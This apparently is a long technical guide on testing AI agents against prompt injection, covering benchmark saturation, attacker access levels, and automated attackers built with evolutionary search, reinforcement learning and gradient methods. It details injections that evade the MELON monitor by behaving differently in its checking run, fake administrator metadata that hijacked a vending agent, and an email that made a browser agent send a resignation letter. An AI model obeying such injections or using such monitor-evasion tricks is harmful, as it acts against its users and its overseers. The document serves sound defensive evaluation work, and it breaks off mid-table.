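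Kurakin and colleagues describe saturation happening twice. They say static attacks such as AgentDojo's had stopped working on new frontier models by mid-2025. This was not true of every model, as Nasr and colleagues' results for an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro showed. Human attackers in a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan did better than the static attacks, repeatedly getting past frontier models' defenses. But by the fall of 2026, the competition's attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time when replayed on recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

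Kurakin and colleagues then built a stronger adaptive attacker and tried it on seven models. The most resistant, Gemini 4 Argon, still followed an injection in 34% of scenarios within 320 queries. That figure isn't directly comparable with the competition's, because the attacker's goals were random, mostly harmless tool calls, such as recording a health measurement. A model might obey such an instruction and still refuse to steal a password. The team had also switched off Google's defenses outside the model. Even so, the results clearly show that frontier models still followed injected instructions, despite their near-zero scores on replayed attacks.

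Saturation also depends on the model. AgentDojo's ASR on the undefended Gemma is 39.5%, which leaves plenty of room to measure an improvement. A suite that is useless for ranking frontier models may therefore still work well for small open ones.

### Keeping a suite useful

The tester first has to fix the suite's mistakes, which otherwise recur in every run. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that some AgentDojo injections overwrote text that the user's task required, such as the amounts on a bill. The agent then failed the task even if it ignored the attack. Correcting this and some overly strict scoring raised GPT-4o's utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%. Another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection whether or not the agent had chosen them. Removing that step cut the attack success rate from 73.6% to 9.3%. After such corrections, the tester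 has to rerun older agents before comparing them with new ones.

New attacks can make a saturated suite informative again, even if nobody adapts them to the agent. Bhagwatkar and colleagues wrote seven templates that disguise an injection as trustworthy background information. An existing AgentDojo attack succeeded in 8% of Slack cases against PromptArmor, a defense that uses a language model to find and delete injections. The new templates succeeded in a further 64%, although some of that gain may come from having seven more tries. New attacker goals also help. CAISI added goals such as mass theft of files and personalized phishing to AgentDojo, and often got the agent to carry them out.

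Testers have four main ways to keep the supply of attacks fresh.

In a held-out suite, the tester keeps some attacks secret so that developers can't train on them. This protection weakens if a developer repeatedly picks the version that scores best on the secret attacks. Outsiders also can't check a secret suite for mistakes. If the secret attacks come from the same source as the training attacks, they test only one style of attack. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, but it learned from GPT-Red, so it may do worse against a different attacker.

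Attacks from competitions bring in ideas that the suite's designers didn't have, but they can't reveal weaknesses that the entrants missed. When OpenAI recreated the Gray Swan scenarios and compared human attacks on GPT-5.1 with GPT-Red's, people succeeded in 13% of scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%. A suite built from the human attacks would have missed most of the scenarios in which GPT-5.1 was vulnerable.

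If attacks developed on one model succeed when replayed on another, the second model has a real weakness, but if they fail, they may simply not suit it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a test. Gray Swan collected 85 records of agents at work and replayed each on the Beam model from the point where an injection could appear, using injections from its automated attacker. The report warns that a model may behave unexpectedly when it has to continue another model's work. It also urges caution in comparing models, because Gray Swan trained the attacker against Claude. Kurakin and colleagues avoided making a model continue another's work by rerunning each model until it had taken the expected steps itself.

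**Generated suites.** A program can write new injections or whole new scenarios for each test. AutoDojo writes new injections, and Ma and colleagues have also released a library of its finished ones. Anyone who replays that library is using a fixed suite again, and it will become outdated like any other. Kurakin and colleagues used Gemini to generate 249 tools in 53 subject areas, then randomly paired user tasks with unrelated attacker goals. A developer could generate a new set this way for every release. However, Gemini also helped check the scenarios, so its blind spots may carry over into the test. The scoring covers only the agent's next step after it reads the injection, so the results are weak evidence about attacks that need several steps.

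### Choosing a use and wording the result

Before running a fixed suite, the tester should decide what the result will be used for.

| Decision | Can a fixed suite support it? |
|---|---|
| Reject a version that follows known injections | Yes |
| Check whether an update brought back an old weakness | Yes, by comparing individual cases |
| Choose between two training methods | Provisionally, if neither trained on the suite and the tester also measures utility |
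| Rank agents that all score near zero | No |
| Release an agent that can send money or private files | No, this also needs an adaptive test |
| Remove another safeguard, such as asking the user to confirm payments | No |

The test itself then takes four steps.

1. Record the versions of the suite, model, prompt, tools and defenses, and the number of attempts per case.
2. Run the same attacks on the agent without its defense. If the ASR is already near zero, the suite can't show that the defense helps.
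3. Read some of the transcripts. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), a static test of 130 pairs of tasks and attacker goals, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of zero under its default prompt. But the transcripts showed that the agent often put off financial actions because it lacked details. The researchers therefore told it to act without asking for clarification, so that inaction would not pass for resistance.
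4. Report the number of successful attacks and the number of cases, together with utility and the kinds of attack that the suite leaves out.

If none of the attacks succeeds, the tester can say that the agent resisted these 629 cases, but not that it resists prompt injection in general. A fuller statement might read: "We tried AgentDojo's standard template once on each of its 629 original cases. The agent never achieved the attacker's goal, and it completed 70 of the 97 user tasks when there was no attack. We did not test adaptive attacks."

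The 629 cases share one template and 27 attacker goals, and real attackers don't choose their injections at random from AgentDojo. Zero successes would put the true success rate below about 0.5% with 95% confidence only if the cases were independent random draws from everything attackers might try.

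## Deciding what the attacker may see and query

Before adding an adaptive attacker to a fixed suite, a tester has to decide what access the attacker will have to the agent's model and what the attacker will know about everything around the model.

### Four levels of access to the model

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before writing each token, it calculates a probability for every possible next token. The levels of access differ in how much of this process the attacker can observe.

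A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Nasr and colleagues distinguish black-box attackers who receive the output probabilities from those who receive only the finished text. A blind attacker gets no feedback before the real attack.

| Access | What the attacker sees | Who has it to a deployed agent | Attack methods it permits |
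|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights, internal states and gradients | Anyone, if the agent runs on an open model; otherwise the developer's staff or someone with leaked weights | Gradient search, plus all the methods below |
| Black-box with output probabilities | The text and the probability of each possible token | The developer, and customers of any service that returns probabilities | Search guided by small rises in the probability of the wanted action, plus the methods below |
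| Black-box with text only | The agent's answers and visible actions | Anyone who can open an account | Rewriting by a person or a language model after each try |
| Blind | Nothing before the real attack | Anyone who can plant text where the agent will read it | Old injections, guesses, and injections developed on another system |

*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls black-box access the most realistic assumption for commercial applications and associates white-box access with open-source models, insiders and leaks. Of the 37 attack studies counted in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), 28 assume black-box access and 9 assume white-box access.

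Attackers described as "text only" can have very different amounts of information. AutoDojo's attacker learned only how many user tasks each injection succeeded on. The human competitors whom Nasr and colleagues recruited could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked. If a test report describes the attacker only as "black-box", readers can't tell which of this information the attacker had.

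An attacker can do much better when it can query the target. OpenAI recreated the Gray Swan competition's scenarios and used GPT-5.5 to attack GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human competitors when it had to write a single injection without testing it. It did much better when it could test injections on GPT-5.1 and revise them, although some of that gain may come from having more tries.

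### What the attacker knows about the defense and the software

An attacker can know a lot about an agent without any access to its model. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* treats knowledge of the agent separately from access to the model. All of its attackers know the agent's prompt templates, tools and tool-call format, but some have the model's weights while others can only query it.

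Evaluators must also decide how much the attacker knows about the user's task. In *On Task, Off Track*, the program that writes the injections has only black-box access to the model, but it receives the user's request, an acceptable answer and the criteria for judging the result. Someone who plants text on a web page will rarely know a stranger's exact request, so this attacker is better informed than most real ones. The paper lists what the program received separately from what the benchmark's builders could see, so readers can easily see this advantage.

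Nasr and colleagues measured how much knowing a defense helps an attacker when they attacked MELON on Llama 3.3 70B. MELON runs the agent a second time and asks it only to summarize the tool results, so to evade it, an injection has to work in the real run and fail in the second one.

Nasr and colleagues first ran their search without telling the attacking model about MELON. The search still succeeded in 76% of scenarios, because it happened to find injections that worked only in the real run. They then gave the attacking model full knowledge of MELON's paper and code. The model soon wrote conditional injections, which told the agent to ignore the malicious part if it was only summarizing a file. The per-scenario attack success rate (ASR) rose to 95%.

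The same search had succeeded in every scenario when Llama had no defense. MELON therefore appeared to lower the ASR by 24 percentage points, but 19 of those points depended on the attacker not knowing about it. The exact split is uncertain because results varied between searches. An attacker who knew about MELON needed no extra access to the model to regain those 19 points, and MELON's design is public.

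Attackers' access varied more in the rest of the study. The attacking model that the team trained against StruQ and Data Sentinel received the method section of each defense's paper. The human competitors didn't know which model they were attacking or that a defense might be running. The search attack used the detectors' confidence scores to judge whether a rewrite had come closer to passing, even when the detector still blocked it. Anyone can download Protect AI's detector and compute such a score, but Google's Model Armor is proprietary. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human attackers the details of every defense.

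### White-box attacks on defenses trained into open models

StruQ and SecAlign train a model to ignore instructions in the part of its input marked as data. Their developers tested them with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a standard white-box attack that adds a string of tokens to the injected instruction. At each step, GCG uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for single tokens. It then runs the model on several hundred of them and keeps the one that makes the attacker's target output most likely. SecAlign's developers reported that GCG hardly ever succeeded against it.

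Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) showed in *May I have your Attention?* that this result was partly due to a weakness in GCG. Using 50 examples and several starting strings, they compared GCG with a version that picked its candidates at random instead of using the gradient. On average, the gradient made almost no difference, so an attacker using GCG got little useful guidance from full access to the weights.

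Pandya and colleagues then built ASTRA, a white-box attack that makes better use of the weights. A language model contains many attention heads, often more than a thousand. Each one divides its attention among the earlier tokens when the model writes the next token. If all of this attention fell on the attacker's instruction, the model would effectively see no other instruction and would probably follow it. ASTRA looks for a string that minimizes

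Σ wₕ (1 − aₕ)

Here aₕ is the share of head h's attention that falls on the attacker's instruction, and wₕ measures how strongly small changes in that head's attention affect the probability of the target output. The researchers ignored the 75% of heads with the least effect. ASTRA then starts ordinary GCG from the string it has found.

Both attacks started from the same strings and had the same amount of computation. The table shows the share of 40 examples in which each attack succeeded against SecAlign.

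| Added tokens | Llama 3 8B: GCG | Llama 3 8B: ASTRA | Mistral 7B: GCG | Mistral 7B: ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 30 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 35 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

SecAlign's developers allowed the attacker 20 added tokens. Real attackers have no such limit, since a web page or an email has room for far more. With 35 tokens, even plain GCG succeeded on 45% of the Llama examples and 70% of the Mistral ones. Pandya and colleagues therefore suggest testing a defense at several lengths to see how quickly it weakens. The position of the extra tokens also helped the attack, because they went before the instruction while the first 20 came after it.

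Each attack ran for 500 steps with 512 model evaluations per step, or 256,000 evaluations per example. Each query in Nasr and colleagues' search was a full agent run, so query counts aren't a fair way to compare white-box and black-box budgets.

Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, gave the attacker even more access, including to checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers usually save while training it. The early checkpoints are still easy to attack. Their method, Checkpoint-GCG, finds a string that works on an early checkpoint and uses it as the starting point for attacking the next one, and so on up to the finished model.

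Tested on 50 examples per model, Checkpoint-GCG succeeded on up to 96% of examples against SecAlign and up to 100% against StruQ. Ordinary GCG succeeded on 6% against SecAlign on Llama 3 8B, and giving it as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG used helped only slightly.

In most of these tests, the attacker only had to make a model without tools begin its answer with "Hacked". *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) points out that the low attack success rates first reported for StruQ and SecAlign also came mainly from this one injected instruction. Yang and colleagues therefore tested 20 examples, each with a different instruction and target phrase. Checkpoint-GCG succeeded on 80% of them and ordinary GCG on 15%.

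Another unrealistic assumption is that the attacker knows the whole prompt, including the user's request. Pandya and colleagues make this assumption and admit it is "often unrealistic". Yang and colleagues relaxed it by optimizing one string on 10 prompts and testing it on 198 others. Against SecAlign on Llama 3 8B, their string worked 75% of the time on the first attempt, while a string from ordinary GCG never worked. The 198 test prompts came from the same dataset as the original 10, and the string did less well on prompts from another dataset.

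An outsider wouldn't have the checkpoints, but may not need them if the weights of both the original and the defended model are public. Yang and colleagues blended these two sets of weights for a Llama model to make 51 intermediate models. Attacking these in sequence succeeded in 90% of 20 examples, with a 95% confidence interval of 70% to 97%.

These studies used small models, so their percentages don't apply to commercial agents, but they found a real weakness in this kind of training. Yang and colleagues first released their results in May 2025, five months before Nasr and colleagues reported bypassing MetaSecAlign, a later defense in the same family, without using gradients.

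White-box access doesn't guarantee a strong attack, as GCG's poor results show. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. Against RPO, the jailbreak defense, their gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time and their text-based attack 98%. A tester who has the weights should still run a text-based attack.

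### How a blind attacker gets feedback

An attacker who hides an injection in a stranger's calendar can't see the stranger's screen and may get only one chance, but can practice first in several ways.

If the agent is a commercial product, the attacker can practice on it through an ordinary account with their own calendar. The victim will have different appointments and word the request differently, so the attacker needs an injection that works in many situations. Yang and colleagues' test on new prompts and CAISI's attacks both suggest that this is possible.

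The real attack can provide feedback too, for example when an email from the agent reaches the attacker. An attacker can plant different versions of an injection in different places and find out which ones succeed. Some of the attack methods covered in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* need only this yes-or-no signal.

Some agents aren't for sale, such as those a company sets up for its own use. An attacker who knows roughly how such an agent works can build a replica and practice on that. OpenAI tested this approach with its automated attacker, GPT-Red, against Vendy, an agent Andon Labs built to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy talks to customers on Slack, tracks stock, sets prices and orders products.

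OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and three goals:

- cut the price of an expensive item in stock to $0.50, the lowest price allowed;
- order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50;
- cancel another customer's order.

GPT-Red first tested attacks on a simulated agent that closely matched the real one. It could send messages to the simulated agent and see which tools the agent called. After many attempts, it found that it could pose as a trusted administrator by adding fake metadata to its message. It then used this attack on the real agent and achieved all three goals, according to OpenAI. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and in July 2026 it said new safeguards were being tested.

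The case shows that an attacker can do all the refining on a copy and still succeed against the original. But it is a single case, and the copy was unusually good. An outsider working from a vague description might build a much less accurate one. OpenAI doesn't report how many messages GPT-Red sent to the real agent, or how well it would have done without practicing on the copy. GPT-Red also sent the attack to the agent as a message, so it didn't have to wait for the agent to find text hidden in a file.

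An attacker who can't build a replica can develop an injection string on an open model and hope it transfers. Transfer depends heavily on how similar the two models are. Yang and colleagues developed a string on their own SecAlign version of Llama 3 8B and tried it on Meta-SecAlign-8B, which Meta built from the newer Llama 3.1 8B with an improved version of the same defense. The string worked unchanged in 64% of cases, but strings developed on Mistral and Qwen models never worked on Meta's model.

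OpenAI also found that attacks often fail on models they weren't developed for. It trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine models, then tried the attacks developed for each model on the other eight. If transferred attacks fail against an agent, that is therefore weak evidence that the agent is safe, because the attacker may have trained against the wrong model.

Few determined attackers have to work without any feedback. A tester who allows none should be able to explain why a real attacker couldn't get an account, build a copy of the agent or use a similar open model.

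### Testing with more access than outsiders have

A developer can give its own attacker information that outsiders can't get. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a test on the Atlas browser's agent. The automated attacker wrote an injection and sent it to a simulator, which ran the agent and returned a full record of its reasoning and actions. The attacker could revise the injection and test it again several times before submitting a final version.

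OpenAI doesn't show users the agent's full reasoning, and says that access to it gave the attacker an "asymmetric advantage". An outsider can see that the agent ignored an email, but an attacker who reads the reasoning may also learn whether the agent recognized the attack or never reached that part of the text.

Judging by the published evidence, the Atlas attacker had black-box access with an unusually detailed view of the agent's text. The post mentions white-box access only as part of OpenAI's long-term plans, and it doesn't mention gradients or output probabilities.

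The extra information helped OpenAI find real problems, such as an email planted in the user's inbox that made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's boss when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks it found and released that version to all Atlas users. But the post gives no success rates, so readers can't tell how likely such an attack would be to work for an outsider.

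GPT-Red's access, as described in 2026, was broader in one respect. OpenAI says it often received token probabilities, sometimes received the full record of the agent's run, and usually saw the user's latest message. OpenAI calls this a realistic attacker. That description is fair for the limits on where GPT-Red could plant text, but less convincing for the information it received, since an outsider would rarely see a victim's latest message.

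The main argument for extra access is that it finds weaknesses sooner. Real attackers can work on an agent for months after its release, and there may be thousands of them. A developer has much less time, and better information can partly make up for that. Yang and colleagues also point out that developers already have the checkpoints needed for the method the paper proposes, and that they can use the successful strings in further training.

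Giving the attacker extra access also prepares the agent for leaks of its weights, system prompt or defense design, which testers should expect under Kerckhoffs's principle.

One objection to these tests is that they exaggerate the present risk. An attack that needs access to checkpoints or private reasoning may be impossible for anyone outside the company. OpenAI acknowledges a similar problem with one of its GPT-Red tests, which left out the safeguards around the model and so gave higher success rates than real attackers would achieve. A developer who treats such figures as the current risk might delay a useful product or add a defense that blocks much legitimate work.

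This is a good objection to using the success rate as a forecast, but not to running the test. An outsider might find the same injection text without the extra access. The developer can check how dangerous the injection is now by trying it on the complete product, with all safeguards on and new user requests. If it works there, anyone who comes up with that text can already exploit the weakness. It is harder to estimate how likely outsiders are to come up with it, and a separate test with only their access gives the best indication.

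A low attack success rate with extra access is encouraging only if the attack used that access well. SecAlign looked nearly perfect against GCG with white-box access, but ASTRA broke it with the same access.

### A rule for choosing and reporting access

The attacker should get at least as much access as the best-placed outsider could obtain while the agent is in use. That means black-box queries through an ordinary account for a commercial product, and access to the weights for an agent built on an open model. The attacker should know everything about the defense except its replaceable keys. The developer should run a second test that gives the attacker any extra information the developer has, and report the two results separately.

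The report should state:

- whether the attacker had the weights, output probabilities or only text, and whether the text included the agent's reasoning, its tool calls or any detector scores;
- what the attacker knew about the defense, the system prompt, the tools and the user's request;
- whether the attacker practiced on the agent itself, a replica or another model, and how many queries it made;
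- which safeguards were on during practice and during the final scoring.

Suppose an attacker who can read the agent's reasoning succeeds in 60% of scenarios, while one with an ordinary account and the same number of queries succeeds in 10%. The 10% figure is the better guide to the risk customers face today from attackers with that skill and number of queries. The scenarios where only the first attacker succeeds show weaknesses that the developer should try to fix before outsiders find them.

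## Building an automated attacker

After settling the attacker's access, the tester needs a way to write injections and improve them. Nasr and colleagues break this work into four repeated steps. The attacker proposes one or more injections, scores them by running the target, selects the most promising, and updates whatever produces the next proposals. In the calendar example, a program could propose eight versions of the malicious entry and run the agent on each. It would then select the two that came closest to making the agent send the email and show them to the language model that writes the next eight.

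The methods differ mostly in what they update. Evolutionary search updates a collection of past attempts, reinforcement learning updates the weights of the model that writes the injections, and gradient search updates the tokens of a single injection.

### Evolutionary search

Nasr and colleagues used evolutionary search for their automated attacks on AgentDojo. Each round went as follows.

1. A controller, which is ordinary software, picks some earlier injections from a database, mixing the best ones with random ones.
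2. A language model called the mutator reads these injections with their scores and writes eight new candidates.
3. The software plants each candidate in the scenario and runs the agent.
4. A second language model, the critic, reads the agent's output and scores the candidate from 1 to 10.
5. The controller adds the candidates to the database with their scores and the written feedback.

At eight queries per round, the limit of 800 queries allowed 100 rounds. The mutator was Gemini 2.5 Pro on its highest reasoning setting. Its standing instructions gave the attacker's goal, the tool calls that would achieve it and the kind of feedback to expect. Past attempts went in a separate message, so the standing instructions never changed and the team could save money by caching them.

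A search that keeps only the top-scoring candidates can fill up with near-copies of one idea. To prevent this, the controller used an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which sorts candidates into a grid by length and diversity and keeps only the best one in each cell. A short, polite request can then stay in the pool even while a long fake policy notice scores higher. Nasr and colleagues also tried a simpler version with a single database. MAP-Elites worked better in a few settings, but they doubt that the choice of algorithm matters much, so a tester can reasonably start with the simpler version.

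### Reinforcement learning

In evolutionary search, the mutator never changes, and earlier attempts affect its output only through its input. Reinforcement learning changes the attacking model's weights so that successful kinds of injection become more likely.

Nasr and colleagues used this method on StruQ, Data Sentinel and the two jailbreak defenses. The attacking model wrote an injection, saw the target's response and a score, reflected on both and wrote a new version. Each session lasted five rounds, and its score was the best of the five. The team ran 32 sessions for each sample, or up to 160 tries, and used the results to update the attacker. They started from a model without safety training, presumably so that it wouldn't refuse to write attacks.

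The update rule was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which most of the trained attackers in this literature use. It compares each attempt with the others in its group. If attempt i earns the reward rᵢ, its "advantage" is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes text with a positive advantage more likely and text with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a success gets a reward of 1 and a failure gets 0. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the success has an advantage of about +2.6 and each failure has an advantage of about −0.4.

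### Gradient search

The white-box attack Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is expensive. Its usual 500 steps of 512 queries produce a suffix of only 20 tokens.

Gradients work well on images because a pixel can become very slightly brighter, and the effect is usually close to what the gradient predicted. Text is made of discrete tokens, so an attack that calculates a direction in the model's embedding space must then jump to a real token, where the prediction may no longer hold. Nasr and colleagues give this as a reason to distrust gradient attacks on text, and add that small changes in wording can shift a model's behavior unpredictably. However, they ran GCG only against the jailbreak defense RPO, not on prompt injection.

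*Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) describes another difficulty that arises with agents. Jailbreak attacks such as GCG usually raise the probability that the model begins its answer by agreeing to help. An injection has to produce one particular tool call with the right recipient or amount, and a model that is more willing to help may still make the wrong call.

*RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) provides the best direct evidence on GCG and prompt injection. On 100 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark, GCG succeeded 21% of the time against the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign and 5% against the 70-billion version. An attacker trained with reinforcement learning on the smaller version succeeded 98% of the time against that version and 99% against the larger one. But GCG is only one gradient attack, and ASTRA has shown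 that a better one can do much more with the same weights.

### When the score is only yes or no

AgentDojo's own check measures only whether the attacker achieved the goal. If the first 100 candidates all fail, they all score zero, and the scores don't show which ones nearly worked. Nasr and colleagues note that this essentially turns the search into random guessing.

Rare successes also hinder reinforcement learning. When every attempt in a group fails, every reward equals the group mean and every advantage is zero, so the attacker learns nothing from that group. If one injection in a thousand succeeds, more than 99% of groups of eight will contain no success.

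The critic in the evolutionary search solves this by reading the agent's output. It might give an injection a 4 if the agent considers the injected request and then declines, but a 1 if the agent never mentions the request. The mutator also reads the output, which may reveal why the agent declined. OpenAI's attacker for the Atlas browser had richer feedback because it could read the agent's reasoning.

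Attackers who can get token probabilities can also use them as a score. Nasr and colleagues scored attacks on StruQ by how probable the target phrase had become, but they didn't find such probabilities useful in their search on AgentDojo.

Chen and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no score with a comparison. Their attacker, AutoInject, remembers the best injection so far, x\*. For each new candidate x, a separate model (GPT-4o-mini) reads the attacker's goal, the user's task and both texts, then judges whether x is more likely to succeed. The probability it assigns to "yes" becomes part of the reward:

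R = α · (attack succeeded) + β · (user's task completed) + γ · P(x is better than x\*)

The weights α, β and γ set how much each term counts, and γ changes during training so that the comparison doesn't outweigh real successes. Candidates in a group now get different rewards even when they all fail, so the attacker can still learn from them. The second term is optional because few real attackers can see whether the agent completed the user's task.

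AutoInject trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model for up to 260 queries on each pair of user task and attacker goal. On 949 AgentDojo cases, it succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash 58% of the time, while the best of six templates succeeded 24% of the time. On GPT-5-nano, the rates were 11.5% and 1.6%. Some of this gain must come from having 260 tries instead of one. GPT-4o-mini, which compares the injections, is given only their text and not the agent's reaction, so it may favor injections that look convincing to it over those that work on the target.

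Critics and comparison models only estimate progress, and an attacker can learn to get high scores from them without hijacking the agent. A tester should use these scores to guide the search but count a success only when the environment's check confirms it.

### Separate tries or one long refinement

An attacker with 100 queries can write 100 separate injections, or write one and revise it 99 times. OpenAI compared these strategies in its paper on GPT-Red.

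The researchers used the same attacking model for both approaches and didn't train it for the task. It made independent attempts in one approach, while in the other it made them in sequence and saw the result of each one. The target was a model from the GPT-5 series, and the attacker had to make it break an instruction from its developer. An example counted as lost if at least one attempt succeeded.

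Both approaches did better with more queries. At the same number of queries, the sequential attacker succeeded on more examples, and its lead grew as the number increased. Since the model was also the same, the lead must come from what the attacker learned from earlier tries. This is stronger evidence that adaptation helps than a comparison between 800 adaptive tries and one static try.

The experiment used direct injections, in which the attacker writes a message to the model, so the size of the advantage may differ for text hidden in a web page. Revising an attack can also take longer than making the same number of independent attempts, because each revision has to wait for the previous result, while independent attempts can all run at once.

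A long search can also get stuck on a bad idea, and most of Nasr and colleagues' searches had stopped improving by 200 queries. A tester with 800 queries could therefore run four searches of 200 each, which keeps the benefit of feedback and gives the attacker four different starting points.

GPT-Red learned to mix the two approaches. In one example from the paper, it wrote a short program to run five variants of an attack five times each, then looked at the results and submitted one that had worked every time.

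### Training an attacker for many scenarios

An attacker that relies on search has to start over in each scenario. A trained attacker takes more resources at first, but it can then write injections for scenarios that were not in its training data.

Wen and colleagues trained such an attacker, RL-Hammer, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Plain GRPO reached about 60% success against an undefended Llama but stayed near zero against models with defenses, because almost every attempt failed, so the attacker had little to learn from. Training on the easy model first didn't help, since the attacker settled on tricks that worked only there. They therefore trained on an easy and a hard target at once. An injection earned the full reward if it worked on both and part of the reward if it worked on one. They also removed the usual penalty for drifting from the original model because it slowed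 learning.

RL-Hammer succeeded against GPT-4o in 98% of test cases and against GPT-5 in 72%. The paper gives a success rate of at least 80% on every target, but its own results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 (77%) are lower. The attacker usually has to train on the target or a similar model. The version trained on GPT-4o succeeded in 56% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1% against GPT-5 and none against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

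*Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026), which used RL-Hammer to test a defense, explains that the data behind these test cases pairs 17 user tasks with 30 attacker instructions and splits the 510 combinations at random. Almost every instruction in the test set must therefore have appeared in training with a different user task. The results show that RL-Hammer can handle new combinations, but they are weak evidence of how it handles new attacker goals. Testing that would require keeping some goals out of training altogether.

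*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) identifies two reasons why plain GRPO fails. The attacker copies its first few lucky successes until all its injections look alike, and then it stops finding new attacks. Even if the injections stay varied, the many failures drown out the few successes when GRPO updates the weights.

PISmith's first remedy is a reward for variety, which applies only when variety falls below a set level. A constant reward would have pushed the attacker toward gibberish. The second remedy multiplies the advantage of each success by

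1 + (γₘₐₓ − 1) · (τ − r̄) / τ

Here r̄ is the share of attempts that succeed, τ is a threshold and γₘₐₓ is the largest multiplier. If γₘₐₓ is 5, for example, the first success after a long run of failures counts almost five times as much as usual. Once r̄ reaches τ, successes count normally.

Yin and colleagues tested both remedies on the smaller Meta-SecAlign, using 13 sets of tasks in which the model answers questions or summarizes text without tools. Plain GRPO had a per-attempt attack success rate (ASR) of 5%. Boosting successes alone raised it to 9%, rewarding variety alone raised it to 57%, and the two together reached 87%. RL-Hammer reached 48% with the same starting model and training data.

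Agents were harder targets. On AgentDojo, PISmith succeeded against GPT-5-nano in 38% of cases within ten attempts. After Yin and colleagues added training tasks from a second benchmark, it succeeded in 75%. The first result alone would have understated the agent's vulnerability by about half, because the attacker had trained on too few kinds of task. Both figures may be slightly too high, because PISmith trained on AgentDojo's Workspace environment, which was also part of the test.

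A university group can afford training at this scale. Wen and colleagues trained RL-Hammer on a single server with Nvidia H200 chips. It generated about 99,000 injections, from eight attempts at each of 310 training cases over 40 passes through the data. By comparison, a search that allows 800 queries on each of 100 scenarios could need 80,000 queries. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* used five A100 chips and 20 passes for each target model.

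*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) uses an even smaller attacker, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained separately for each target. Each attacker wrote eight injections for each of 108 new examples and 100 examples from its training. Testing on both sets is good practice because a large difference in results would show that the attacker had memorized answers instead of learning a method.

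Trained attackers commonly settle on a single strategy. RL-Hammer often ended up with one opening and closing that it wrapped around any malicious request. A real attacker can reuse that wrapper without the attacker model, but it gives the tester only one vulnerability to fix. Different training runs found different strategies, so a tester should train the attacker more than once.

### GPT-Red: training attacker and defender together

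OpenAI announced GPT-Red in July 2026 and uses it only internally. It began as a copy of GPT-5.5, and its training took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models. OpenAI calls this the largest documented safety training run.

GPT-Red can change one tool result or a few ordinary files that the target will read, such as a search result or a downloaded market report. It can't edit privileged files, such as the one where users keep standing instructions for their agent. Automated checks reject attacks that break these limits. OpenAI made the training scenarios from ordinary tasks for its models, including web browsing, email, calendars and programming. The attacker's goals included stealing private data, running untrusted code and deleting files. Some attacks were images, such as a coffee receipt with a malicious address printed on it.

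The training method is self-play, in which GPT-Red and a varied group of target models learn at the same time. OpenAI calls the targets defenders. One round works like this:

1. The software picks a task, a defender, an attacker goal and a place for the injection.
2. GPT-Red writes drafts and tests them on the defender. Its feedback can include comments from judge models.
3. GPT-Red submits a final attack, which earns nothing if it breaks the rules.
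4. The software inserts the attack and lets the defender continue its task from that point.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one if it resists and finishes the user's task.
6. Both models update their weights.

As the defenders learn to resist one kind of attack, GPT-Red has to find another. In OpenAI's smaller experiments on this process, the attacker's success rate dropped each time the defender learned to block a strategy, then rose again when the attacker found a new one. Later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against nearly every version of the defender.

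An attacker trained against only one defender often settled on a narrow type of attack, while one trained against several defenders that resisted different attacks had to probe each for its particular weakness. Attackers also used a narrower range of attacks, and did worse on unfamiliar models, when the defenders' weights didn't change during training.

GPT-Red successfully attacked nearly every model it was tested against, including production models up to GPT-5.5. It also did better than human red teamers on one set of scenarios, although OpenAI warns that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

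In another test, GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 each tried to steal data from a programming agent in ten scenarios that were new to GPT-Red. OpenAI ran each attacker three times. Both made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. Self-play therefore seems to have helped most on the scenarios where an untrained attacker would have made the agent look safe. The test was small, though, with ten scenarios and one target.

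### Testing a model with the attacker that trained it

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The 0.05% failure rate that OpenAI reports for GPT-5.6 Sol covers only direct injections, such as chat messages meant to make the model reveal a secret PIN. It doesn't measure how often the model obeys text hidden in an email or web page.

OpenAI's paper gives separate results for indirect injection.

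| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result | Independence from its training |
|---|---|---|
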